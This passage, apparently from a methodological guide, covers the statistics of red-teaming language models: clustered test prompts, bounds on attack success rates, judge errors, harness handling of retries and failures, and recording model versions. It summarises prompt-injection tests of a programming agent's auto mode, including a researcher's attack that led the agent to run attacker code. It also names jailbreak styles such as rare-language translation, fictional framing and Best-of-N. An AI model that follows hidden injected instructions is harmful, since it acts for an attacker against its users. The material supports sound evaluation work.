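Qiu (2026) measured this effect in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, using a mathematics test that generates many variants of each school problem from a template. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, the score varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Ordinary 95% intervals were no wider in the second case and contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation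 within templates was 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.7, so the 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones.

The loss can also be small. On a programming test, Qiu found a typical correlation of about 0.04 between tasks from the same code repository. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random increased the standard deviation by only 25%. On three tests of Anthropic models, Miller found that standard errors that account for groups were 1.1 to 3 times as large as those that ignore them. All these tests measured capability, so the figures do not apply directly to red-teaming. But Beyer and colleagues describe the prompts in AdvBench as highly repetitive in structure, so it is doubtful that those prompts are independent either.

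A tester who knows the groups can calculate a standard error across them, but this works poorly with only a few groups. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small grouped tests, only a Bayesian model that represented the groups gave correctly sized intervals. Qiu estimated ρ from earlier results on other questions and used it to widen the ordinary intervals. On the mathematics test, this brought coverage for one-attempt scores to between 93% and 98%. Coverage was as low as 76% for scores that counted a question as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, so coverage for an any-of-k rate needs a separate check.

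### Zero successes in 720 attempts

The uncertainty in a measured success rate depends heavily on which attempts the tester counts as independent. A test of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is an example. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested the agent on 72 scenarios in which hidden instructions are meant to hijack it. The agent ran in Auto Mode, where an automated check reviews its actions instead of asking the user to approve each one. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The count appears to be per model, because the 5.83% success rate Anthropic gives for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar mode matches 42 of 720.

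With no successes in 720 attempts, made up of 72 scenarios run ten times each, the upper 95% bound on the success rate is 0.4% if all the attempts were independent. If the ten runs of a scenario always gave the same result, there were effectively only 72 independent attempts, and the bound is 4%. We can't tell which assumption is closer to the truth, because there are no successes to show whether they cluster within scenarios. The 4% bound is safer because it holds however the success probability varies between scenarios. It is also the upper bound on the share of similar scenarios in which at least one of ten runs would succeed. Both bounds would be higher if several of the 72 scenarios were variants of one attack.

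About three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger broke Auto Mode with a new attack. He reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, written as wunderwuzzi (2026), that Opus 5 ran an attacker's code in 60% to 80% of a small number of runs when asked to summarize a website. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the main version of the attack succeeded in three of five runs, and that two forms of a second version succeeded in three of five and four of five.

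With three successes in five runs, the attack's true success rate could be anywhere from 15% to 95% (the Clopper-Pearson interval). If Rehberger chose these versions because they had done well in the same runs, the observed rates are probably too high as well. Still, chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference between this result and Anthropic's. If the attack's success rate were 4%, only about one in 1,600 sets of five runs would have three or more successes.

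Both results can be correct because they concern different attacks. A confidence interval applies only to the population the tester sampled, which here was the kind of scenario that Trajectory Labs produced. Those attacks were also at a disadvantage because their developers had optimized them against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models in the results. Rehberger designed his attack for Opus 5 in Auto Mode. Running the original scenarios ten times as often would have lowered the bounds but provided no information about his attack.

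The test also provides little evidence about how much Auto Mode contributed. Without additional safeguards, the same attacks had an average success rate of only 0.09% against Anthropic's latest models. If that average covers the same three models, it corresponds to two successes in 2,160 runs, compared with none in 2,160 with Auto Mode. Even if Auto Mode had no effect, two independent successes would both fall in the runs without it a quarter of the time. The attacks succeeded in 19% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, but they succeeded too rarely against the Claude models to measure the effect of an added defence.

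Kaur explains why stronger attacks can provide more evidence than extra runs. Suppose an attack would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failure is then nine times as likely if the system is safe. With a fixed list of prompts that succeeds 0.1% of the time against an unsafe system and 0.05% against a safe one, a tester would need about 4,400 failures in a row to get the same evidence. These rates are illustrative, and a tester rarely knows the real ones. An attack that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe systems provides no evidence about whether a system is safe.

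### How many attempts to plan for

Comparing two rates takes far more data than measuring one, because both are noisy and the difference between them is often small. *PresenceBench* recorded six safety failures in 72 cases under one set of instructions and one in 72 under another. The difference is 6.9 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 15.7. If the instructions made no difference to the failure rate, a difference at least this large would occur about 12% of the time.

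A tester can calculate the necessary size before starting. Power is the chance that the test detects a real difference of a given size. To detect a difference between true rates a and b with 80% power, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each of the two groups needs about this many independent attempts:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) ] / (a − b)²

| True rates | Independent attempts per group |
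|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | 72 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 5% and 8% | 1,055 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |

A list of 100 to 500 prompts is too short to supply the 1,055 independent goals per group needed to separate 5% from 8%. With 100 different goals in each group and one attempt at each, a tester could detect a rise from 5% with 80% power only if the rate reached about 17%. Repeated attempts can make up only part of the shortage. If ρ were 0.39, as in the invented results, ten attempts per goal would have a design effect of 4.5, and separating 5% from 8% would take about 4,750 attempts at 475 goals in each group.

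Using the same goals in both groups usually helps, because a goal that is hard for one target tends to be hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out of the difference. Miller's version of the formula accounts for this and for repeats. In one of his examples, with 198 shared questions, raising the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

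These calculations assume that the tester fixes the number of attempts in advance. Stopping when the result looks good introduces a bias. Suppose an attacker with a true success rate of 30% stops at the first success and reports one success divided by the number of attempts. The reported rate is 100% if the first attempt works and 50% if the second does. The average over many such reports is 52%. Some harnesses save money by moving to the next goal after the first success. This does not affect the any-of-k rate, but it distorts an estimate of p that divides successes by attempts for each goal.

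A developer can create the opposite bias by rerunning a batch after each small change to the harness and stopping at the first batch with no failures. If the true failure rate is 5%, a batch of 20 attempts has a 36% chance of containing no failures, and the chance of getting such a batch within five tries is 89%. The rule of three shouldn't be applied to the last batch alone, which would give an upper bound of 15%, because that ignores the discarded batches.

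Comparisons have the same problem. If a tester checks for a significant difference at ten evenly spaced points and stops as soon as one appears, the risk of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. Testers can plan for early stopping. With five scheduled checks, for example, testing at a significance level of about 1.6% each time keeps the overall risk near 5%. If a tester decides in advance to stop at the c-th success, with c at least 2, and reaches it after N independent attempts at one goal, (c − 1)/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the success rate p.

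## How much of the result comes from the judge and the test software?

The confidence intervals in the previous section treat every recorded success as real. In practice a judge misses some harmful replies and flags some safe ones, and collecting more replies does not remove those errors. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for their effect on the expected result:

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

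Here, a is the true success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags.

Suppose 2% of replies are harmful, and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 3%. Of 10,000 replies, 200 are harmful and 9,800 are safe. The judge flags 180 of the harmful replies and 294 of the safe ones, so the measured attack success rate is 4.7%, more than twice the true rate. About 62% of the flagged replies are false alarms, because safe replies far outnumber harmful ones.

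With the same judge, a true rate of 80% would be measured as 72.6%, because the misses now outnumber the false alarms. The two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of 23%. Unless the errors cancel like this, the raw rate is unbiased only if the judge is perfect, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out.

A judge can score well on a labelled benchmark and still have this problem. The open-source scanner garak, which runs large sets of attack prompts, ranks its judges by F1 score. F1 combines the TPR with precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful. If half the replies in a benchmark were harmful, the judge in the example would have a precision of 97% and an F1 of 0.93, which garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* grades as "Excellent". If 2% were harmful, the same judge would have a precision of 38% and an F1 of 0.53, or "Moderate". The TPR and FPR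 are more useful to report because they do not depend on the share of harmful replies.

### Different judges, different winners

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 requests from AdvBench, and scored the results in three ways. The first is a keyword rule that counts a reply as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between replies. The third is a Qwen3 model following the instructions of StrongREJECT, a published scoring scheme in which a refusal scores 0 and any other reply scores up to 1, depending on how specific and convincing it is. A score above 0.5 counts as a success.

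| Attack | Keyword rule | Classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional story | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic ranked first under the keyword rule and last under the model judge. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final replies from one target and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These replies contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help an attacker.

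The other two judges also disagree, and neither is always stricter. The classifier gave the translation attack a far higher score than the model judge did, but found no successes for the fictional story. Some of these differences may come from different definitions of success. The model judge's reliability is unproven, because nobody checked its verdicts against independent human labels in this experiment, and two of the attacks used the same Qwen3 model to write or select their prompts.

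The gap was also wide without any attack. In the earlier test of Llama 2 7B Chat with 100 replies to each unaltered request, the any-of-100 rate was 100% under the keyword rule, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the model judge. The 100% rate means only that every request got at least one reply without a listed phrase. Some of those replies were incoherent text that contained words from the request.

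Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, isolated the judge's effect by scoring the same stored replies twice, once with garak's default judges, most of which are simple text rules, and once with the model Grok-4.1. They collected about 23,000 replies from three models in 25 of garak's attack categories. The two sets of scores differed on more than 5% of replies in 22 categories and on more than half of replies in six.

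With a third model, GPT-5.2, as the reference, the default judges correctly judged 72% of replies in the 22 categories and Grok correctly judged 89%. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% when Grok replaced only 17 of the default judges, because some simple rules did better than Grok. GPT-5.2 also made mistakes. One of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand and disagreed with GPT-5.2 on 14, ten of which GPT-5.2 had wrongly flagged as successes.

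Erez and colleagues estimate that the choice of judge can raise or lower a category's ASR by up to 33 percentage points. This is a worst case, which assumes that all of a judge's errors are in the same direction.

Even with one judge, the ASR depends on the cut-off. *Reading the report*, part of the manual for Strands Agents' toolkit for testing AI agents, includes a sample report in which six attacks have scores of 0.95, 0.82, 0.70, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The software counts 0.30 as a breach, so the ASR is 67%. With Nguyen and colleagues' cut-off, it would be 50%.

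### Comparing systems with an imperfect judge

A comparison can still rank targets correctly if the judge's error rates are the same for every target, but they often differ. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is 76% for the first system and 90% for the second, and its false positive rate (FPR) is 16% for the first and 30% for the second. The measured rates are therefore 46% and 60%, which makes the second system look less safe although the true rates are equal.

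Chouldechova and colleagues found signs in published work that a judge's errors can depend on the model being tested. One group of researchers noticed that their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of behaving safely for a harmful reply, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Another group's judge flagged replies that consisted only of a special marker, such as the end-of-text marker. Errors can also depend on the attack. Attacks that append strings of nonsense may produce more confused replies, and Microsoft (2026) reports that the model judges in PyRIT, its red-teaming software, sometimes flagged replies that were merely off topic.

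Ordinary significance tests do not account for errors in the judge's scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports simulations in which tests on raw judge scores found differences that did not exist far more often than the intended 5% of the time. When the tests used a set of human labels to correct the scores, the rate stayed close to 5%.

The simplest correction solves the judge-error formula for the true rate:

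a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the procedure. People label a sample of replies that the judge has also labelled, and the tester uses the sample to estimate the TPR and FPR. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) shows that testers can adjust a release threshold in the same way. With the judge in the first example, a developer who wants a true rate below 2% should require a measured rate below 4.7%.

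The accuracy of the correction depends on the human-labelled sample. Suppose people check 100 safe replies and find that the judge flagged three. The Wilson interval for the FPR then runs from 1.0% to 8.5%. An FPR of 1.0% would give a corrected rate of 4.2%, and an FPR of 4.7% or more would give a rate of zero or below. A hundred labels are therefore far too few to correct a rate of a few percent. It may be less work for people to read every flagged reply than to label a large enough sample. In the first example, they would read 474 of the 10,000 replies, which would remove all the false alarms and leave a rate of 1.8%. The remaining error comes from the 20 harmful replies that the judge missed.

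### How retries multiply false alarms

The retry formula applies to false alarms as well as to real successes. If the judge has an FPR of 1% and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 safe replies is:

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

A target that refused every request in the test would then have a measured any-of-100 rate of about 63%. Nguyen and colleagues calculate a rate of 39.5% for 50 attempts per goal. Keeping the rate below 5% at 100 attempts would require an FPR of about 0.05%. By the rule of three, a tester would need nearly 6,000 safe replies without a false alarm to show that a judge is that accurate.

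Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers the any-of-k rate for the same FPR. If a judge wrongly flagged every reply to one goal in 100 and made no mistakes on the others, its FPR would still be 1%, but only 1% of goals would be falsely marked as broken. A tester cannot tell from the average FPR whether errors cluster, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the whole procedure, including the selection of replies, not just single verdicts.

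A further problem arises when an attack uses the judge's scores to pick its best reply from hundreds, because the reply it picks may be one that the judge misread rather than a harmful one. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people check the verdicts of leading model judges on replies from a range of attacks and models. On average, the judges did no better than chance. They conclude that judge errors explain some of the reported gains from attacks such as Best-of-N, which uses the random text changes described earlier. Accuracy was much higher in the garak test, at 89%, but that test took its reference labels from another model and covered different attacks. Using one judge to guide the attack and another to score the final replies reduces the risk of counting misread replies as harmful, provided that the two judges don't make the same errors.

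### Requiring ten verdicts to agree

Asking the judge several times can remove some of its random errors. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) count an attack as successful only if the judge returns "harmful" ten times out of ten. They tested four attacks on five open models. The judges were two versions of Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Compared with a single verdict, the ten-verdict rule lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points, but the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. For one attack, the rate fell from 96% to 80%.

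When the judge's temperature was 0, ten verdicts gave exactly the same ASR as one, so randomness in the judge caused the whole drop. This suggests that the judge was scoring the same stored reply each time, since new replies from the target would also have varied. If so, the test measured how consistent the judge was, not how reliably the attack worked.

Monteuuis and colleagues describe the effect of raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 in two ways. In their summary, they write that it inflates the single-verdict attack success rate (ASR) by up to 54 points. In their results, they report that it lowers the ASR by 15 to 54 points, with one attack falling from 86% to 32% under the ten-verdict rule. The arithmetic supports the second description, since a reply that the judge flags 90% of the time gets ten "harmful" verdicts in a row only 35% of the time, and one flagged half the time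 gets them 0.1% of the time.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The results section refers to a set of ten prompts, but the appendix calculates confidence intervals for 1,000. With ten prompts and five runs of each, the 95% interval around 86% would be 74% to 93% even if all 50 runs were independent.

A lower ASR is also not necessarily more accurate. The next table shows several rules applied to the judge from the first example, assuming a true rate of 2% and judge errors that are independent from one verdict to the next.

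| Rule for counting a success | Real successes counted | Safe replies counted | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 90% | 3% | 4.7% |
| At least two of three verdicts | 97% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| All three verdicts | 73% | 0.003% | 1.5% |
| All ten verdicts | 35% | practically none | 0.7% |

The ten-verdict rule removes the false alarms but also discards two-thirds of the real successes. A majority of three comes close to the true rate. No rule corrects a mistake the judge makes every time, and adding different judges may not help much either. In the garak test, a majority vote among three models was right 88.1% of the time, slightly less often than Grok alone.

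Setting the judge's temperature to 0 makes its verdicts more repeatable but does not correct wrong ones. On a hosted service, it may not make them fully repeatable. When Monteuuis and colleagues sent harmless questions to two Claude models ten times each at temperature 0, the replies were identical 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

The all-of-k rule means something different when each verdict is about a new reply from the target. The expected rate is then the average of p^k over the goals, where p is a goal's chance of success on one attempt. If p is 30%, ten attempts all succeed about six times in a million, although at least one succeeds 97% of the time. Monteuuis and colleagues argue that a prompt that works every time is more dangerous than one that works by luck, and the all-of-k rate suits an attacker who needs that reliability. But it would hide real failures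 when attackers can retry. A tester can avoid this by using repeated verdicts to settle the label of each stored reply, then counting the goals with at least one confirmed success.

### Attempts without a verdict

Some attempts give the judge nothing to score, for example because the connection timed out or a filter blocked the reply. Suppose 1,000 attempts produce 20 successes, 780 refusals and 200 blocked replies. If the harness counts the blocked replies as failed attacks, the ASR is 20 / 1,000, or 2.0%. If it excludes them as errors, the ASR is 20 / 800, or 2.5%.

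The 2.0% is correct for a test of the whole target system if the filter is part of that system. The 2.5% covers only the attempts that got past the filter, and it isn't the rate for the model without the filter, because the filter probably blocked some of the most dangerous replies. Without the filter, from none to all of the 200 blocked attempts could have succeeded, so the rate could be anywhere from 2% to 22%.

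Current tools have different defaults for such cases. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* covers Inspect, *Reporting* covers the garak scanner, and Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Custom Prompt Sets Report* covers a commercial product. Microsoft describes how PyRIT handles filters. DefectDojo, which imports security findings, lists the possible outcomes of an attack.

| Tool | Documented treatment |
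|---|---|
| Inspect | Scores whatever the target produced before a content filter stopped it; stops the run at the first error unless the tester allows some |
| PyRIT | Counts a filtered reply as a refusal; records timeouts and rate limits separately as errors |
| garak | Leaves unscoreable replies out of the total |
| Strands Agents | Leaves out attacks that ended in an error |
| Palo Alto Networks | Leaves out attacks that ended in an error |

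The tools also count repeats differently. According to its package page, garak collects five replies per prompt by default. It reports both the share of all replies that were harmful and the share of prompts with at least one harmful reply. Palo Alto Networks' commercial tool also runs each prompt several times but counts at most one success per prompt.

Strands Agents marks an attack that ended in an error as "passed", and its manual tells users to check a separate "state" field instead. A script that counted only the "passed" values would report a target that crashed on every attack as perfectly safe. Strands Agents also records an error when the model that writes the attacks refuses to do so, unless the messages it had already sent caused a breach. A harness without this rule would count the refusal as a successful defence by the target.

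Averaging can also hide missing verdicts. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* explains that Inspect leaves a sample unscored if it cannot read the judge's verdict. But if a tester runs a sample twice and one verdict is unreadable, the default average uses the other and reports no unscored samples.

Leaving out errors avoids biasing the success rate only if they are equally common among successes and failures. Suppose a target complies in 100 of 1,000 attempts, and half of the compliant replies time out because they are long, while the short refusals never do. The harness records 50 successes in 950 completed attempts, or 5.3% instead of 10%. If the target is equally likely to comply with every goal, retrying the timed-out attempts still gives 5.3%, because each new harmful reply has the same even chance of timing out.

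Retries can also raise the ASR. UK AISI warns that if only certain inputs cause errors, those inputs may be more likely to succeed because the harness "re-rolls" them more often. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of attempts, 5% succeed and 5% end in a refusal. If the harness treats a block as a temporary error and retries up to three times, 17% of the recorded attempts will succeed instead of 5%. If the judge's connection fails and the tester has turned on sample retries, Inspect can also rerun the whole sample, so the target answers again.

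A limit on the length of replies affects the judge as well as the target. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the ASR in HarmBench fell as targets were allowed to write more, possibly because the judge's error rates depend on length. A reply cut off after a promising first paragraph might be judged a success, even though the missing part would have shown that it was useless. A reply cut off before its harmful details can be judged a failure. The harness should record when it cuts a reply off, and the tester should validate the judge on replies of the same length.

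Early stopping can end the attempts at a goal too soon if the judge wrongly marks one as successful, as happened in the Best-of-N tests. If a human reviewer rejects the verdict, the harness needs to resume the attempts.

### Rerunning until the test passes

Rerunning a test does not always produce new data. promptfoo's *Caching* explains that promptfoo, another evaluation tool, stores successful responses for 14 days by default and reuses them for identical requests. Each repeat within a run has its own stored reply, so the first run contains real variation, but a second run within the 14 days can return the same replies. The results would then look perfectly stable even if the provider had changed the model behind an alias between runs. Errors are not stored, so the second run would combine old replies with new ones for the attempts that had failed. Testers who want new replies have to turn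 the cache off.

New replies allow the bias described earlier, in which a developer reruns a batch until it passes. If a release check fails half the time and the developer allows three tries, it passes with a probability of:

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

If the developer required all three tries to pass, the same target would pass only 12.5% of the time.

A similar mistake can make a useless fix look effective. The Strands Agents manual advises developers to rerun the cases that led to a breach after they change the system, and describes a case that flips from "breach" to "defended" as "your verification". But a case with a p of 50% will flip half the time even if nothing has changed. Suppose an attack has a p of 10% on each of 100 goals. One run will produce about ten breaches, and a rerun of those ten will produce only about one, so a developer who had changed nothing would appear to have fixed about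 nine of the ten problems.

To verify a fix, the developer needs to know how often the attack worked before. If it succeeded half the time, five failures in a row after the change would be good evidence that the fix worked, because they would occur only 3% of the time if the success rate had stayed the same. If it succeeded 20% of the time, the developer would need 14 failures in a row to bring that probability below 5%.

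Some reruns are legitimate, such as those after a server crash. The developer should decide in advance which errors justify a rerun, and keep every earlier result. Inspect supports this. When a tester retries a failed run, Inspect writes a new log instead of overwriting the old one, and when it retries a sample, it stores the errors that caused the retry. Readers can use these records to count how many tries a pass took and check whether the retried samples had different results from the rest.

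## What must be recorded before a failure can be attributed to a particular model?

One product name can cover several systems, so even a complete log of attempts and retries does not show which system produced the replies. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safety classifiers, separate programs that screen requests for dangerous content. A sister product, Claude Mythos 5, has no such classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, could answer instead.

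*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5's score on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond depended on how the testing company Vals AI handled refusals. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when each refusal counted as a wrong answer.

How often the fallback model answers depends on the test. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, recorded a fallback to Opus 4.8 on 2% of tasks in a test of everyday professional work, but Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Red-team tests contain many such requests, so a red-team test of "Claude Fable 5" with the fallback turned on could mostly measure Opus 4.8.

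The date of each test must also be recorded, because a model can change while keeping the same name. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June after the US government restricted it over a cybersecurity jailbreak (a way around its safeguards). AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the model returned on 1 July with the jailbreak addressed. Its name had not changed. If an attack worked on 10 June and failed on 2 July, the results would seem to contradict each other in a table without dates.

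### The layers of a target system

At least ten layers can change a safety result. For each layer, the table shows what an outsider can see when the provider hosts the model, and how a tester can pin or record that layer.

| Layer | What it affects | Visible on a hosted service? | How to pin or record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The probability of every token, including refusals | Only as a name | Hash of the files for open weights; snapshot name for a hosted model |
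| Tokenizer and chat template | How the software splits text into tokens and marks who is speaking | Rarely | Hash of the files for open weights; usually impossible for a hosted model |
| System prompt | The model's standing instructions | The tester's own, but often not the provider's | Store the full text |
| Default sampling settings | How random the replies are | Partly, in the manual | Set every value the service accepts |
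| Reasoning effort | How much the model reasons before it answers | Usually | Set it explicitly |
| Numerical precision | Rounding, and so near-ties between tokens | Rarely | Record the number format |
| Serving software | Batching, kernels and processing of images | At most as a code for the configuration | Record version and launch settings, or store the code |
| Input and output filters | Which requests and replies get through | Sometimes, in a response field | Record the version and cut-off of the tester's own filters; store the field for others |
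| Routing and fallback | Which model answers | Only if the response names the model | Turn fallback off or name the fallback model; store the name for every attempt |
| Tools | What an agent can read and do | The tester's own, but not the inner workings of the provider's | Store definitions, versions and permissions |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash, so testers who record the same hash used the same weights. Their target systems may still differ, for example if they used different chat templates, the patterns that wrap each message in markers before it reaches the model.

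Serving software can record some of this automatically. By default, vLLM, a widely used open-source server, sends a fingerprint containing its version number and a short hash of its configuration, including the model's identity, the number format and the attention routine. The operator can replace the fingerprint with any text or omit it. vLLM's documentation does not list the chat template or outside filters as part of the fingerprint, so testers should store those separately.

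Published results rarely identify all these layers. In a safety table in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), some entries have a date, such as GPT-5 (2025-08-07), and some give the 8-bit number format FP8. Others are listed only as "Gemini 2.5 Pro" and "R1". A reader trying to repeat the R1 test could not tell from the table which release or precision to use.

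### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise

In January 2026, OpenAI pointed the alias gpt-realtime-mini to a December 2025 snapshot and told users who needed the previous snapshot to request gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06. A tester who had recorded only the alias could still have found the old model. Finding an old version is harder with the ChatGPT alias chat-latest, because OpenAI's update notices give no dated name to request.

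OpenAI's 2025 API reference, the manual for programs that query its models, does not count a change in behaviour between dated versions of a model, called snapshots, as a breaking change. It warns that the same messages could work differently with two snapshots of GPT-4o and advises developers to use pinned versions and run their own tests.

Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, and it gives an improved version a new ID. The promise does not cover the aliases of older models. Anthropic's *Models overview* explained in 2025 that these aliases typically moved within a week of a new release, so the release date alone does not show which model answered during that week. Testers can look up the model ID behind an alias with a query described in Anthropic's *Mendapatkan Model*, an Indonesian edition of a manual page.

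Google also offers an alias that always points to the latest stable Gemini model, according to documentation for its Vertex AI service quoted in *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026). The alias is therefore unsuitable as a red-team test's only record of the model.

Companies that host other developers' models have their own rules for retiring them. Under its *Retired models policy*, Databricks has redirected requests for Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 19 November 2026. A harness that requests version 3.6 by its exact name now gets a different model, so the name in the request doesn't prove which model produced the response.

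The response may contain better evidence of which model answered. Anthropic's responses name it in a "model" field, and some services that use OpenAI's format add a "system_fingerprint". Microsoft tells users of its hosted OpenAI models to check the fingerprint for changes in the backend (the provider's hardware and software). But this field can be empty, and a new value does not show what changed, as the developer Schmalbach points out. A constant value is also weak evidence that nothing changed, since the provider decides what the fingerprint covers.

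Providers eventually retire snapshots. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for public models in *Model deprecations*. It retired claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, the snapshot used as an example earlier, on 30 November 2026, and requests to it on Anthropic's own service now fail. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates and recommended replacements. On 2 June 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it would remove three image-model names on 1 December.

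A model may remain available from another host after its developer retires it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it for another 143 days. A tester could have repeated an old attack there, though with different serving software and possibly different filters. Once every host has retired a closed model, the stored replies are the only evidence left, but a new judge can still rescore them.

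The record should include the API version, because even a model that is still available may not accept the old settings. Anthropic removed temperature, top-p and top-k (a similar limit on the tokens the software can pick) from the API version dated 2026-10-21. Under that version, a stored configuration that sets the temperature to 0 returns an error with any model.

### What a snapshot leaves open

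A snapshot name fixes less of the system than it appears to. Anthropic's promise doesn't cover the request router, or the safety classifiers and sampling software mentioned near the start. If a previously stable model ID starts to behave differently, Anthropic considers a change in this infrastructure the most likely cause. This matters a lot for red-teaming because a classifier update can change the attack success rate much more than a small change in the weights can.

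OpenAI's changelog lists several changes to models whose names stayed the same. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by changing its serving software and said that the weights were the same. In March it fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 encoded images, and in September it fixed a similar bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. After the September fix, OpenAI recommended that developers who use image inputs rerun their evaluations. An attack that hides instructions in an image could work better once the model can read the image properly, even though its safety training is the same.

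Default settings can also differ between models. The default reasoning effort was medium for GPT-5, none for GPT-5.1, and medium again for GPT-5.5. A tester who compared GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 at their defaults would change both the model and the reasoning effort, and a difference in the success rate could come from either.

Developers may deliberately hide some changes from users. When Fable 5 launched, its system card, the developer's report on the model's tests and safeguards, described a measure against requests about developing advanced AI models. In *AI Waves 13*, robotwave quotes the card as saying that it "will not be visible to the user". On an estimated 0.03% of traffic, Anthropic could make the model less helpful by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or lightly fine-tuning it. An outsider could not have told these replies from the model's normal ones. According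 to Tech Jack Solutions, Anthropic reversed the policy on 11 June 2026, and flagged requests now go visibly to Opus 4.8.

The standard for a failure can also change. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that links its content policy to particular model versions. If the judge decides whether a reply breaks the provider's usage policy, the tester should store the policy text. Otherwise, a later test may apply a new definition of harm to an old model.

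Testers can attribute a failure to the weights only if they can change the weights while keeping the other layers constant. This is possible when they run an open-weight model on their own machines. For a hosted model, they can usually claim only that a named snapshot, reached through a named service with stated settings, failed between two dates.

### Has served behaviour changed in practice?

Abraham and Bucknall call a change "silent" if it materially affects users but the provider does not disclose it. They scored nine companies that serve their own models on 29 questions about disclosure, using public documents, archived web pages and ordinary API access. The average score was 16.4 out of 37 points, with Meta lowest at 8 and OpenAI highest at 23. These are some of the results:

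| What the provider does | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers versioned or dated model names | 9 |
| Documents a name that pins one snapshot | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Marks safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot used in its safety tests | 1 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the served system is the tested one | 0 |

Chatbots were harder to trace than APIs. None of the seven providers that also run a comparable chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using.

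One author did the scoring, and the other then checked the evidence behind the scores. More importantly, the study measured what providers disclose, not how their models behave. It therefore shows that a silent change could easily escape notice, but not how often one happens. In the study's clearest example of a changing model, the changes were documented, but the name deepseek-chat stayed the same through ten releases in 19 months, so a result labelled only "deepseek-chat" could belong to any of ten versions.

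Abraham and Bucknall also found that it is technically possible for hosts to identify models more precisely. Replicate labels every deployed version with a content hash and keeps older versions available. Together AI publishes the number format of the models it hosts, including the 4-bit format it uses for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Another host, Groq, serves the same weights without stating their number format. Outsiders still have to trust that a host runs what its label describes.

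*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes an older and widely cited case, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested GPT-4 in March and June 2023. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The main objection is that this fall may reflect a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability, because a correct program fails the test if the model puts formatting marks or a sentence of explanation around it. Red-team tests have the same weakness. If a model starts to word its refusals differently, a judge that searches for fixed refusal phrases will record more successful attacks, even though the model refuses as often as before.

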